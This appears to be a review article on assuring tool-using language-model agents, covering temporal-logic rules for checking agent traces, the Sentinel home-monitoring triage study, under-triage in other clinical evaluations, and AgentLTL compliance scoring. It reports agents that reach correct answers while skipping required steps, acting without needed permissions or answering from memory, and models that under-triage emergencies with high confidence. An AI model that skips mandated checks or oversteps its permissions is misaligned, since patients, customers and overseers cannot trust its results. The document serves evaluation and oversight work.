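# Assurance requirements for tool-using language-model agents in clinical triage, enterprise workflows and retrieval-grounded question answering

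## Tool-using agents, written procedures and what assurance means

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. A tool-using agent is a system in which such a model works through a task step by step, choosing and making calls to outside software. A call may look up information or change something, such as a booking or a patient's record. Developers build these agents to sort patients by urgency (clinical triage), process refunds and bookings for companies (enterprise workflows), and answer questions from documents the agent looks up first (retrieval-grounded question answering).

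People who do such work by hand usually follow a written procedure, a set of steps and conditions in ordinary language. An agent can skip a step and arrive at the right result, so correct results alone are weak grounds for relying on it. Assurance means evidence and argument that justify relying on a system for a stated use.

### The agent loop and the trace

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for writing procedural rules and checking agents against them. It describes an agent as four parts: a language model, a set of tools, an environment that runs the tools, and a context window, which holds the text the model works from. At each step, the model writes its reasoning and proposes a tool call, with a tool name and arguments. The environment runs the call and returns a result, which joins the context so that the model can use it when choosing the next call. The loop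 continues until the model gives a final answer or uses up its budget of calls.

The trace is the ordered record of this activity. Each entry holds the tool name, the arguments, the result and the position in the sequence. The trace leaves out the model's reasoning because, as *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) argues, reasoning affects the outside world only through the tool calls it leads to, so irreversible harm comes from those calls. However, a list of calls does not show whether the agent told the user the truth. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) therefore adds the agent's messages to the record and compares them with the data the agent had read.

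Two runs from Elkoussy and Perez show why the trace matters. Both start from the same question about a codebase and end with the same correct answer.

- Trace A: search, read_file, grep (a text search), then the answer.
- Trace B: the answer, with no retrieval calls before it.

The procedure requires the agent to search before answering, open a file, and name only things that appear in a tool result. Trace A meets all three requirements. Trace B meets none of them, and the model answered from what it had learned in training. A grader who compares only the two answers cannot tell the runs apart.

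### What a skipped step costs

In clinical work, the best-documented errors of this kind are made by people. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England, cites an analysis of safety incidents from 2005 to 2013 that found 18,079 involving drug allergy, including 6 deaths, 19 severe harms and 13,071 near-misses. In most of the incidents, staff had prescribed, dispensed or given a drug to a patient whose allergy to that drug or its class was already known.

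Agents that act for patients also skip steps. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 recent models three times on each of 47 simulated cases based on real patient-advocacy work, such as finding out which insurer pays for a walker and then ordering it. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke a procedural rule in 254 (28%) of those successful runs. In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a permission it needed. This work is administrative, not triage, but some of its errors are just as irreversible, such as releasing records to the wrong party.

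In enterprise work, a skipped step can mean refunding a customer who wasn't entitled to it, or giving account details to a caller who never proved who they were. *trajectory-judge* (2026) calls this a skipped precondition. Cao and colleagues looked for such failures in τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail service tasks, and concluded that 27% to 78% of the reported successes hid violations. GPT-5 made most of those judgements, so the figures include its mistakes. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) gives a higher figure for the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, where 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score (83%) contained at least one violation. The model tested was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now well out of date, and the violations vary greatly in seriousness. In some, the model added two prices in its text instead of calling the required calculator, and in the example given the sum was right.

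In question answering, the harm from skipping the documents is harder to notice, because an answer from memory reads just like one from the documents and is often correct. It goes wrong when the documents have changed since the model was trained, such as after a company revises its leave policy. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ContractEval*, describe such failures as "unwarranted rather than visibly wrong".

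### An example procedure

The following triage procedure is invented and much too short for real use, but its four rules differ in ways that affect how each can be checked.

- **R1.** The agent reads the patient's allergies and current medicines before it recommends a drug.
- **R2.** If the patient reports a red-flag symptom (a sign of a possible emergency, such as crushing chest pain), the agent escalates the case to a clinician.
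- **R3.** Any dose that the agent states appears in the protocol it retrieved.
- **R4.** The agent's message to the patient is not falsely reassuring.

Suppose the agent does everything through tools, with one each for reading allergies, reading medicines, questioning the patient, searching the protocol, recommending a drug, escalating and sending a message. The trace then records the patient's replies as tool results and the agent's messages as tool arguments.

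### R1 and R2 in temporal logic

Software can check a trace against an English sentence only after the sentence is rewritten as a constraint, a rule in a form that the software can evaluate. Many systems that check agents use constraints written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about the order of events. Amir Pnueli introduced it for computer programs in 1977. Its smallest units are propositions that are true or false at each position of the trace. For example, *escalate* is true at a position where the agent calls the escalation tool. The signs ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then". Six other operators express timing. They apply here to finite traces because an agent's run ends.

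| Operator | Name | Meaning at a given position |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | There is a next position, and p is true there. |
| F p | eventually | p is true here or at some later position. |
| G p | always | p is true here and at every later position. |
| p U q | until | q becomes true here or later, and p is true at every position before that. |
| p W q | weak until | As "until", except that q may never happen, in which case p stays true to the end. |
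| p R q | release | q stays true up to and including the position where p becomes true, or to the end if p never does. |

R1 becomes:

(¬recommend W read_allergies) ∧ (¬recommend W read_medicines)

Under R1, the agent must read both the patient's allergies and current medicines before it recommends a drug. W, the weak form of "until", lets the agent skip either reading if it never recommends a drug. U would require both readings in every run, so an agent that only told a patient the clinic's opening hours would break R1.

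R2 becomes:

G(red_flag → F escalate)

The formula requires that if a red flag appears at any position, the agent escalates at that position or later. It sets no deadline, so an agent that is told of chest pain, asks ten more questions and then escalates has satisfied it.

Both formulas can be adapted to other settings. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a refund policy that requires approval before payment. This can be written as ¬refund W approve, which has the same form as half of R1.

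### Safety, liveness, grounding and judgement

R1 and R2 differ in when a breach becomes certain. Alpern and Schneider gave the standard definitions of safety and liveness properties in *Defining Liveness* (1985). A rule is a safety property if every execution that breaks it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. A rule is a liveness property if every partial execution has some continuation that satisfies it. They also proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. The strong "until", for example, forbids a recommendation before the reading (safety) and requires that the reading happen (liveness).

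Their definitions apply to infinite executions. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) gives the version for finite traces, in which a property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, an initial segment whose continuations all violate the property.

R1 is a safety property. Once the agent has recommended a drug without reading the allergy record, reading it afterwards does not undo the breach, which occurs at a definite point in the trace. Software can therefore check each proposed call against R1 before it runs. R2 is a liveness property, because after a red flag the agent can always escalate on the next call. Xiao and colleagues handle rules of this form by keeping the rule "active" while the response is outstanding and marking it as failed if the session ends without one, by which time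 the patient may have left. A limit such as "within three calls" would make most breaches visible during the run, though a session that stops before the limit would still need a check at the end.

R3 is a grounding rule. An answer is grounded if the text the agent retrieved supports what the answer states. To check R3, software extracts each dose from the message and looks for it in the protocol text the agent had retrieved by then. A message with an unsupported dose breaches R3 the moment it is sent, so R3 is also a safety property.

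R4 has the same form, and its formula is simple: G(message → ¬falsely_reassuring). The difficulty is in evaluating the predicate, the true-or-false test that the formula relies on. Whether "this is probably nothing to worry about" is false reassurance depends on the symptoms, so checking for particular wording can't settle it. A person or an LLM judge, meaning a language model that decides whether a text meets a criterion, has to decide. Vasudevan and colleagues found 134 rules of this kind in their cases and left them all out of the automatic grade. This makes the grade reproducible, but a pass doesn't show whether the agent followed those 134 rules.

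R2 partly shares this problem. Its formula specifies timing exactly, but software still has to decide when *red_flag* is true. For example, a search for "chest pain" misses a patient who says it feels like an elephant is sitting on their chest.

### Specification, verification, validation and enforcement

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, divides the field into three stages. Specification turns human requirements into formal constraints, and the full set of constraints representing a procedure is also called its specification. Verification checks whether the agent's behaviour meets the specification. It can take place before a run, if the whole plan exists by then; during the run, call by call; or afterwards on the finished trace, when it is too late to prevent harm. Enforcement is the response to a breach, such as blocking the call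 or passing the case to a person.

Validation checks whether the specification itself is right. Dantas and colleagues do not make it a separate stage, but they warn that without it, a checker using a wrong formula can pass an unsafe plan.

Suppose an agent subject to R1 sees two patients in one session. It reads only the first patient's allergies and medicines, then recommends drugs for both. This satisfies the formula for R1 because the agent did the readings before making any recommendation, but whoever wrote the English sentence did not mean to allow it. Requiring the formula to hold separately for each patient fixes the problem, and first-order versions of LTL such as AgentLTL can express that requirement.

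Other faults are in R1 itself. R1 requires the agent to read the allergies, so an agent that reads "penicillin" and recommends amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, complies. (*trajectory-judge* has a separate label for this failure, "ignored observation".) R1 also leaves out pregnancy and kidney function, which a clinician would want to know about before choosing many drugs. Finding these gaps takes medical knowledge, which checking traces against R1 doesn't provide.

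R1 also depends on an accurate allergy record, because an agent can follow R1 perfectly and still act on a false entry. Xiao and colleagues separate what the agent must guarantee from what its environment must provide, and the accuracy of the record belongs to the environment. NICE lists poor documentation of drug allergy as a major problem and notes that primary care computer systems often cannot distinguish an allergy from an intolerance.

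### Assurance and certification

Verification results provide assurance only as part of a larger argument. *Systems and software engineering*, a 2019 ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, treats assurance as grounds for justified confidence and sets out those grounds in an assurance case, where argument and evidence support stated claims. For the triage agent, one claim might be that it does not recommend drugs to which the patient has a known allergy. Traces checked against R1 would be part of the evidence. The case would also need evidence that the agent acts on what it reads and that the records are accurate, and an argument linking all this evidence to the claim. The standard covers the design, development and testing of a system but not continuously managed services, a gap that matters for an agent whose operator may change the underlying model at any time.

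Certification is a narrower term for a formal statement by a person, body or program that a system meets stated requirements. Its value depends on those requirements and the supporting evidence, whatever legal duties may come with it. Developers of procedure checkers are cautious about certification. Elkoussy and Perez want their compliance score, the weighted share of constraints that a trace satisfies, to be one signal among several and not a sufficient certification. Singh and colleagues write that their method is "not a compliance guarantee".

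Two questions remain open when software checks an agent's procedure. The first is who confirms that the rules are right. Elkoussy and Perez assign the task to domain experts, who must write and review the constraints, but they do not study how experts might get them wrong. In BABA-Bench, a language model drafts the rules for each case, expert advocates correct the draft, and their version then counts as the truth. Software then confirms that each case has at least one safe route. This check would expose rules that no agent could satisfy together, but it could still pass a rule that is wrong.

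Even when the rules are right, an automated pass covers only one run, and the same agent may fail the same case on the next run. Claude Opus 5, one of the two top scorers on BABA-Bench, reached every outcome without breaking a rule in 52.5% of its runs, but it did so in all three attempts on only 27.7% of the cases.

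## Sentinel: testing a triage agent against clinicians

AnsibleHealth, a US company that monitors people with chronic illnesses at home, developed a triage agent called Sentinel. When a patient takes a blood pressure, oxygen or weight reading on a home device, Sentinel decides how soon someone should respond. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) compared its decisions with those of six clinicians. The researchers graded the urgency level Sentinel chose, not the steps it took, so the study is a good test of how much assurance we can get from results alone.

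Home monitoring has often produced more alerts than staff can handle. In Tele-HF, an earlier heart failure trial, the average patient set off 35 alerts requiring staff contact in six months, and monitoring did not reduce deaths or readmissions. In a later trial, TIM-HF2, doctors staffed a monitoring centre day and night and deaths fell by 30%, but few health systems could afford to do the same. Sentinel's model fees are about $0.34 per reading.

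### How Sentinel rates a reading

Sentinel runs on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced. It has 21 tools, most of which fetch parts of the patient's record, such as diagnoses, medicines, past readings, hospital stays, clinical notes and phone calls. For each new reading the agent decides what to look up, makes between 6 and 24 tool calls, and finishes with one of four levels:

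- **Emergency:** contact the patient within 60 minutes.
- **Urgent:** contact the patient within 24 hours.
- **Monitor:** review the reading within 14 days.
- **Not an issue:** do nothing.

One case shows why the lookups matter. An 87-year-old woman weighed 72.05 kg, and most clinicians who saw the reading rated it "not an issue". Sentinel found that she had left hospital the day before, that she took a diuretic, and that her weight had been below 69 kg until about two days earlier. Such rapid weight gain often means the body is retaining fluid. Sentinel rated the reading urgent, and of two doctors who later reviewed the case, one agreed and the other rated it an emergency.

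### The study and its main results

Kim and colleagues used 500 readings from 340 patients, all from one 24-hour period in 2026. Three clinicians, drawn from a group of three doctors and three nurse practitioners, graded each reading without seeing each other's ratings or Sentinel's. The level that at least two of them chose became the reference answer. On 33 readings all three chose different levels, which left 467 for the main analysis.

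Sentinel caught 23 of the 24 emergencies (95.8%). It flagged 92 of the 104 actionable readings (emergency or urgent), a sensitivity of 88.5%, and correctly left 311 of the other 363 unflagged, a specificity of 85.7%. It matched the reference level exactly in 69.4% of readings. Where it differed, it usually rated the patient as more urgent than the clinicians had (105 over-triaged, 38 under-triaged). It rated 56 readings as emergencies, and the clinicians agreed on 23 of those.

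A simple set of thresholds, such as systolic blood pressure above 140, flagged even more of the actionable readings (102 of 104) but raised 148 false alerts, compared with Sentinel's 52. It also rated all 24 emergencies as urgent, which would have allowed staff a day to respond when the patient needed contact within the hour. All 24 still count as successes in the score for "actionable" readings, so the separate emergency figure should be reported with it.

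The team also ran Sentinel five times on each of 100 readings, and it gave the same level all five times for 83 of them. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, was 0.85. For the emergency level alone, the 95% interval was wide, from 0.37 to 1.00, because only 18 of the 500 runs gave that level.

### The comparison with individual clinicians

To compare Sentinel fairly with each clinician, the team used the other two reviewers' shared rating as the reference and scored both the clinician and Sentinel against it on the same readings.

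| Clinician | Emergencies caught: clinician | Emergencies caught: Sentinel | Actionable caught: clinician | Actionable caught: Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 25 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Doctor 2 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 14 of 22 | 19 of 22 |
| Doctor 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 16 of 26 | 23 of 26 |
| Nurse practitioner 1 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 16 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Nurse practitioner 2 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 20 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
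| Nurse practitioner 3 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 16 of 25 | 24 of 25 |

Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that Sentinel beat every clinician on both measures. It beat them all on emergencies, but nurse practitioner 2 caught one more actionable reading than Sentinel. The abstract also gives Sentinel's emergency sensitivity as 97.5% (39 of 40). That total adds up the six rows, and because three clinicians saw each reading, it can count the same emergency more than once. Excluding nurse practitioner 2 would raise the clinicians' total from 60% to 72%.

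The method also removes difficult cases. It excluded readings where the two remaining reviewers disagreed, because these had no reference. This accounted for between 36% and 46% of each clinician's readings.

### What the reference answers can support

The reference ratings came from a small panel of clinicians who often disagreed. Two clinicians gave a reading the same urgency level only 59.7% of the time, and all three reviewers agreed on 42.8% of readings. Clinicians who were shown a reading a second time repeated their own rating only about three times in four. If the reference is the most urgent level chosen by any of the three reviewers, Sentinel's sensitivity for actionable readings falls from 88.5% to 80.0%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because the study did not track patient outcomes.

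Sentinel and the clinicians also did different tasks. Sentinel searched the record itself and took a median of 94.5 seconds. The clinicians worked from a summary that the team had prepared, and their individual medians ranged from 7 to 28 seconds, although they had no time limit. They may well have been more thorough with a real patient. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could explain some of the gap.

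Two doctors reviewed the 17 cases in which Sentinel had rated a patient at least two levels above the majority. After discussion, they classed none as true over-triage, but in 6 they settled on a level below Sentinel's, and the study counts these as "debatable". The doctors could read Sentinel's reasoning before deciding, which may have swayed them. Nobody reviewed the 38 under-triaged cases in the same way, although those errors are more likely to harm a patient.

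AnsibleHealth funded the study, and its founder and chief executive conceived it and helped write it up. All six clinician reviewers are co-authors affiliated with AnsibleHealth. An outside team would need to repeat the work before anyone relied on it heavily, though these ties do not make the results wrong. The study's stated limitations include its use of a single organisation and a single model, its uncertain reference and its lack of patient outcomes. The study also did not check whether Sentinel performs equally well across age, sex and race.

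### How many emergencies a test needs

The figure of 23 out of 24 matters most for safety, but it is based on very few cases. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99.9%, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5. If 5.1% of readings are emergencies, as in the study, a service that receives 1,000 readings a day, the volume Kim and colleagues use in their cost estimate, would see about 51 emergencies a day. Across the interval, it could miss anywhere from one emergency every two or three weeks to eleven a day.

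A simple calculation gives the size of test that would settle the matter. If an agent misses a share p of emergencies, the chance that it gets through n of them without a miss is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, that chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, the test needs 2,995 emergencies with no misses. One miss raises the requirement to about 4,700. A perfect score on Sentinel's 24 emergencies would have shown only that the miss rate was below about 12%.

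At the study's rate of emergencies, it would take about 58,000 readings to include 3,000 emergencies. Sentinel could process these readings for around $20,000, and the service described above would collect them in two months. Establishing the reference is the hard part because three clinicians per reading means about 175,000 ratings, and clinicians who agree with each other 60% of the time cannot reliably identify a failure that happens once in 1,000 emergencies.

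The calculation also assumes that the agent does not change and that the cases are independent. Sentinel's 500 readings came from 340 patients, so some are related and the interval understates the uncertainty.

### Under-triage in other evaluations

Other teams have tested language models on triage, mostly by giving them a written case with no tools, and their results vary widely. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* cites earlier studies in which agreement between models and human raters ranged from a kappa of 0.125, close to chance, to 0.899. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 228,104 visits to children's emergency departments and found that it picked the sicker of two children 73% of the time.

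*Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) cites trauma systems' goals of at most 5% under-triage and at most 35% over-triage. Sentinel's rates were 8.1% and 22.5%, respectively. The comparison is loose, since home readings are not trauma cases, and about two thirds of Sentinel's under-triage was between its two lowest levels.

The most worrying result comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026), which tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, already in public use, on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The tool recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke but under-triaged 52% of emergencies overall, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation*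 (epocrates, 2026) reports that the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when the description played down the symptoms. The 960 responses come from only 60 cases, so the 52% is less certain than it would be if each response came from a different case.

Wording and instructions can also lower the error rate. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of advice to patients, added prompting cut Mistral Large 3's under-triage rate from 32.6% to 9.6%, while over-triage rose by less than two percentage points. A triage result therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested, and changing either calls for a new test.

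Summary scores can hide under-triage completely. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), which covers primary care in Nigeria, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model. The model looked perfectly safe on a lenient score because it referred every emergency, but it downgraded 77 of 100 emergencies from "refer now" to "refer today". The threshold rules in the Sentinel study failed in the same way.

Small samples also make error rates uncertain here. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026), a simulation of a hospital outpatient queue, reports a 7.7% miss rate for critical patients and calls it comparable to disagreement between human triage staff. That rate comes from missing one of 13 critical patients, and its exact 95% interval is 0.2% to 36%. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, the four leading model set-ups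 made no severe under-triage errors, but the authors warn that a zero in their sample does not guarantee safety in use.

A common safeguard is to pass a case to a person when the model is unsure. This works only if the model's stated confidence drops when it is wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-rated 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. *ELICITED* (2026), which tests triage through conversation, also found that a model could place a patient from the two most urgent levels in the two least urgent without a matching drop in confidence.

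### Evidence from live use

All these tests used written cases or past records. A prospective study, which follows patients once the system is in use, could show whether they get help sooner or come to less harm. Kim and colleagues plan one for Sentinel.

*Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues of a triage aid used in practice. With the aid, nurses more accurately identified the patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the emergency department faster. The nurses still made the decisions, so the result is weak evidence about how well an agent would triage alone.

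Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported on 3 December that Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina will extend a voice agent called Sage to all eight of its locations. Sage records the reason for each call and filters out requests that are not clinical. Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, reports that the share of calls that went straight to triage nurses fell from 75% to 26% in a pilot, with a projected saving of 7,200 staff hours a year.

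These figures measure workload. As Yesil points out, fewer calls to nurses do not show that decisions are safer, because a low-grade fever in a patient on chemotherapy can signal a life-threatening infection that the agent has to catch. To find out whether it does, Duke would need to review a sample of the calls that never reached a nurse and count the urgent symptoms among them. Sage's maker, Ellipsis Health, announced in April 2026 that it was adding another company's triage protocols to the product, which would at least give reviewers a standard to check the calls against.

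### The steps that nobody checked

Even a much larger study of Sentinel's ratings would not test the procedure it follows to reach them. Sentinel chose its own lookups, which Kim and colleagues present as a strength. They did count the tool calls, and found that Sentinel fetched the patient's demographics, diagnoses, medicines, past encounters and history of readings in all 500 runs. If a clinic had required the agent to read the medicines before rating a patient, Sentinel would probably have complied every time, judging by these counts.

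Other counts are harder to interpret. Sentinel opened the clinical notes in 54% of runs, but the study had no written rule for when the notes were necessary. Without one, nobody can tell whether that rate was right or whether Sentinel skipped notes that a careful nurse would have read.

Sentinel had some written rules about its conclusions, including one against escalating a case solely because the patient had had no recent clinical contact. The team used two language models to sort the 105 over-triaged cases by type, and about 15 fell into a group where Sentinel had escalated medically complex patients after weeks without contact. Some of these escalations may have broken the rule and others may have had further grounds, but the study doesn't report which.

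The authors give a limit of 120 seconds per run, yet a quarter of the 500 runs took longer than 131 seconds, and one of the published examples took 273. They report no failures, so either the limit applied to something other than the whole run or it did not work. The system also approved every tool call automatically, including commands in a general-purpose shell, which Sentinel used in about a tenth of runs. Checking the traces could have cleared up these points without further clinical judgement.

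### The case for judging triage by results

There are good reasons to judge a triage agent more by its results than by its steps. A patient with a dangerous reading needs a call within the hour, whichever parts of the record the agent opened. Good clinicians also reach the same decision in different ways, so scoring agents against a fixed list of steps could penalise sensible shortcuts and reward pointless lookups.

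Written rules can also be flawed. The thresholds that Sentinel outperformed drew on clinical guidelines, and software followed them perfectly, but they still flagged more than half of all readings. An agent that scored 100% for compliance with them would have overwhelmed the staff with alerts.

An agent can also reason well and still give bad advice. DHInsights reports that in one case ChatGPT Health described the danger signs of early respiratory failure in its explanation and then told the patient to wait. A reviewer who checked only whether the explanation included the right observations would have passed the response.

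This argument is convincing within limits, and it means that no check on the agent's steps can replace a test of results. But it supports measuring what happens to patients, as TIM-HF2 did, whereas the Sentinel study measured agreement with clinicians. Testing results also does little to detect rare failures, because it takes so many cases to find them. A check on the agent's steps can cover every run, including the thousands in which nothing urgent happened, and can find a failure before a patient is harmed.

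### Testing the verdict and the reasons for it

*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) covers a different kind of triage, in which a model decides whether a hospital must report a safety incident to the state. Its designers wrote down the required facts first, starting from Minnesota's list of 29 reportable events. A language model broke each legal clause down into "clause cards", which list the conditions that decide the verdict and the facts that establish them, and people then checked and corrected every card. The team generated 5,074 cases from these cards. In some, a deciding fact is missing and the model has to ask for it. In others, the law is unclear and the right response is to pass the case to a person.

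Overall verdict accuracy did not capture several of the models' weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the right verdict in 95.3% of cases, the best of 15 models, but scored only 65.5 out of 100 for citing the correct legal basis. GPT-5 was right in 90.2% of cases overall but recognised just 7.8% of the unclear cases and declared most of the rest reportable. When a deciding fact was missing, even the strongest models sometimes answered without asking any questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 9.4% of these cases and GPT-5.5 in 16.0%.

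The clause cards also partly answer the question of who confirms the rules. Besides the check on the cards, two patient-safety experts reviewed 90 of the finished cases and agreed with the intended answer in 87. For cases with complete information, they agreed with 28 of 30 verdicts. The best models score about 98% on such cases, so small differences between them may reflect errors in the answer key. The incidents are also synthetic and less messy than real reports.

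### Scoring a diagnosis against clinical guidelines

Few clinics have anything as tidy as a clause card, but most have guidelines. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, use them to estimate whether an agent's diagnosis is correct. Their method, GLEAN, works on a completed run:

1. Software finds guidelines that match the agent's final diagnosis.
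2. For each step of the run, an LLM judge answers whether the step fits the guideline. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes the step's score, s, between 0 and 1.
3. The software converts the scores to log-odds and adds them up, giving later steps more weight.
4. A statistical model, fitted to 100 runs with known answers, turns the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right.
5. If that probability is too close to even, the software looks up another guideline, and also checks whether the steps fit a competing diagnosis just as well.

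With one guideline and T steps, the total in step 3 is:

S = Σ β^(T − t) × ln(s_t / (1 − s_t)), summed over steps t = 1 to T

The team set β to 0.5 because early steps, taken with little information, are noisy. Each step therefore counts half as much as the one after it, and a step four places before the last has one-sixteenth of the last step's weight. An agent that skipped an essential early check could still get a high score, whereas under a strict rule such as "read the allergies first", the run would fail outright.

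GLEAN reached an AUROC of about 0.95 across three abdominal diseases, using real hospital records. AUROC is the chance that a correct run scores higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. Much of this performance depended on the guidelines. In a simpler version of the method, AUROC was 0.86 with the full guideline text, 0.76 with a short abstract and 0.63 with none. Performance also varied by disease. With the larger of the two models tested, 4% of the more confident half of diverticulitis runs were wrong, compared with 28% for pancreatitis.

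Three clinicians who reviewed 50 runs with GLEAN's scores beside them rated the tool 4.67 out of 5 for usefulness and said it helped them see where to look. Zhang and colleagues intend it to be used this way, alongside a qualified person. They note that guidelines can be flawed or out of date, and GLEAN cannot detect this.

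## AgentLTL: scoring an agent's steps against written rules

GLEAN uses a language model to judge how well each step fits a guideline. AgentLTL, which Elkoussy and Perez published in July 2026, is stricter. People write the procedure as exact constraints, and ordinary software checks whether a trace satisfies each one, so the same trace always gets the same score.

A language model would be less dependable at this job. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, found that models reason less accurately about the order of events when the events are further apart and there are more constraints. A long triage session with many rules has both problems.

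### Recording the trace

AgentLTL stores the trace in the form described earlier. In one published run, the agent had to fetch a list of numbers with one tool, pass each even number through a second, and add up the results with a third. Its trace has five calls: `tool_a` returned 8, 2 and 46, three calls to `tool_b` each returned 11, and `tool_d` added the three 11s to make 33.

The software works only from this stored record, so an auditor can score a run months later, or rescore it against corrected rules, without running the agent again.

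### Writing rules about the trace

AgentLTL has the timing operators described earlier, plus a set of ready-made predicates. These are some of them:

| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| Called(t) | The agent called tool t at least once. |
| CalledN(t, n, =) | The agent called t exactly n times. |
| Before(t₁, t₂) | The first call to t₁ came before the first call to t₂. |
| CalledWith(t, a) | At least one call to t included the arguments a. |
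| WithinSteps(t₁, t₂, k) | A call to t₂ came within k positions of the first call to t₁. |

Before(read_allergies, recommend) looks like a natural way to write half of R1, the rule that the agent reads the patient's allergies and medicines before it recommends a drug. But Before is false if the agent never called one of the two tools, so, like the strong "until", it fails an agent that never recommends a drug. The author has to allow for that case:

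¬Called(recommend) ∨ Before(read_allergies, recommend)

where ∨ means "or". Like the original formula for R1, this version lets an agent read one patient's allergies and then recommend drugs for two, because Before compares only the first call to each tool.

Quantifiers deal with cases like this. A quantifier applies a rule to every item in a list that the software extracts from the trace. If D is the list of patients for whom the agent recommended a drug, the rule becomes:

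∀p ∈ D. CalledWith(read_allergies, {patient: p})

The sign ∀ means "for every". The software builds the list, puts each patient into the formula in turn, and requires all the resulting formulas to be true. The agent must now read both records, though the rule no longer requires it to read them first. To restore that order for each patient, the rule writer would have to write a custom predicate, which AgentLTL allows.

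A "for every" rule counts as true if its list is empty. That is correct when the agent recommended nothing, but the list can also be empty because the software looked for a field named "patient" when the tool's field is named "patient_id". The rule would then pass on every run, and the mistake would not show in the score.

### The compliance score

The compliance score is the weighted share of constraints that the trace satisfies:

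C = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of constraint k, and sₖ is 1 if the trace satisfies it and 0 if not. For their benchmark, Elkoussy and Perez sorted the constraints into six layers and gave each layer a weight.

| Layer | What it checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | The agent took the required branch and not the forbidden one. | 2 |
| Arguments from the prompt | The agent copied the values in the task correctly. | 1.5 |
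| Whole sequence | The tools appear in the full required order. | 4 |
| Pairwise order | One particular call comes before another. | 3 |
| Call counts | The agent called a tool the required number of times. | 3 |
| Exact arguments | Every argument is right, including values computed on the way. | 1 |

Exact arguments have the lowest weight because one early arithmetic error makes every later value wrong, and the agent would lose points for each. The run that ended in 33 satisfied all six constraints, which had a total weight of 17, so it scored 1. If the agent had called the adding tool before `tool_b`, it would have failed a sequence constraint of weight 4 and scored 13/17, or 0.76.

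### Why a skipped allergy check can score 0.90

Suppose a clinic writes ten constraints for its triage agent and weights them equally. One requires the agent to read the patient's allergies before recommending a drug, and another requires it to record the patient's preferred language. An agent that skips only the allergy check satisfies nine of the ten and scores 0.90, the same as an agent that fails only to record the language.

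Averaging over many runs hides the omission further. If the agent skips the allergy check for one patient in ten and otherwise does everything right, its mean score is 0.99. AgentLTL does list which constraints each run failed, but a manager who sees only the average would have no reason to check that list.

Giving the allergy check a heavier weight only partly helps, because whatever the weight, good marks on other rules still make up for part of the omission. If the check had nine times the weight of each of the other nine rules, an agent that skipped it but followed the rest would score 0.50, but those nine rules would then share only half the total weight.

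The clinic could prevent that trade-off by setting the score to 0 whenever a run breaks a mandatory rule, or by reporting mandatory rules separately as pass or fail, but AgentLTL's formula does neither.

People who examine health workers face the same choice. Tappan, Freeland and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, asked nine judges which items on a 48-item checklist for physical therapy students were essential to patient safety. All nine had to agree on an item, and 14 items qualified. The judges then set a pass mark of 85% for these items and 66% for the rest. Examiners also gave 85 students an overall pass or fail, and these decisions were associated with the safety score but not significantly with the total score. Only 12 students failed, so the estimate is imprecise.

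A student can miss two of the 14 safety items and still meet an 85% pass mark. Other examiners don't allow students to miss any critical safety steps. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes training in Nigeria for fitting hormonal IUDs, where trainees needed 80% of the ordinary steps and every critical step to pass. *The Storm Within* describes a Norwegian nursing exam with a 60% pass mark for each station, but a student who gives an injection without verifying the drug or the patient's identity fails outright.

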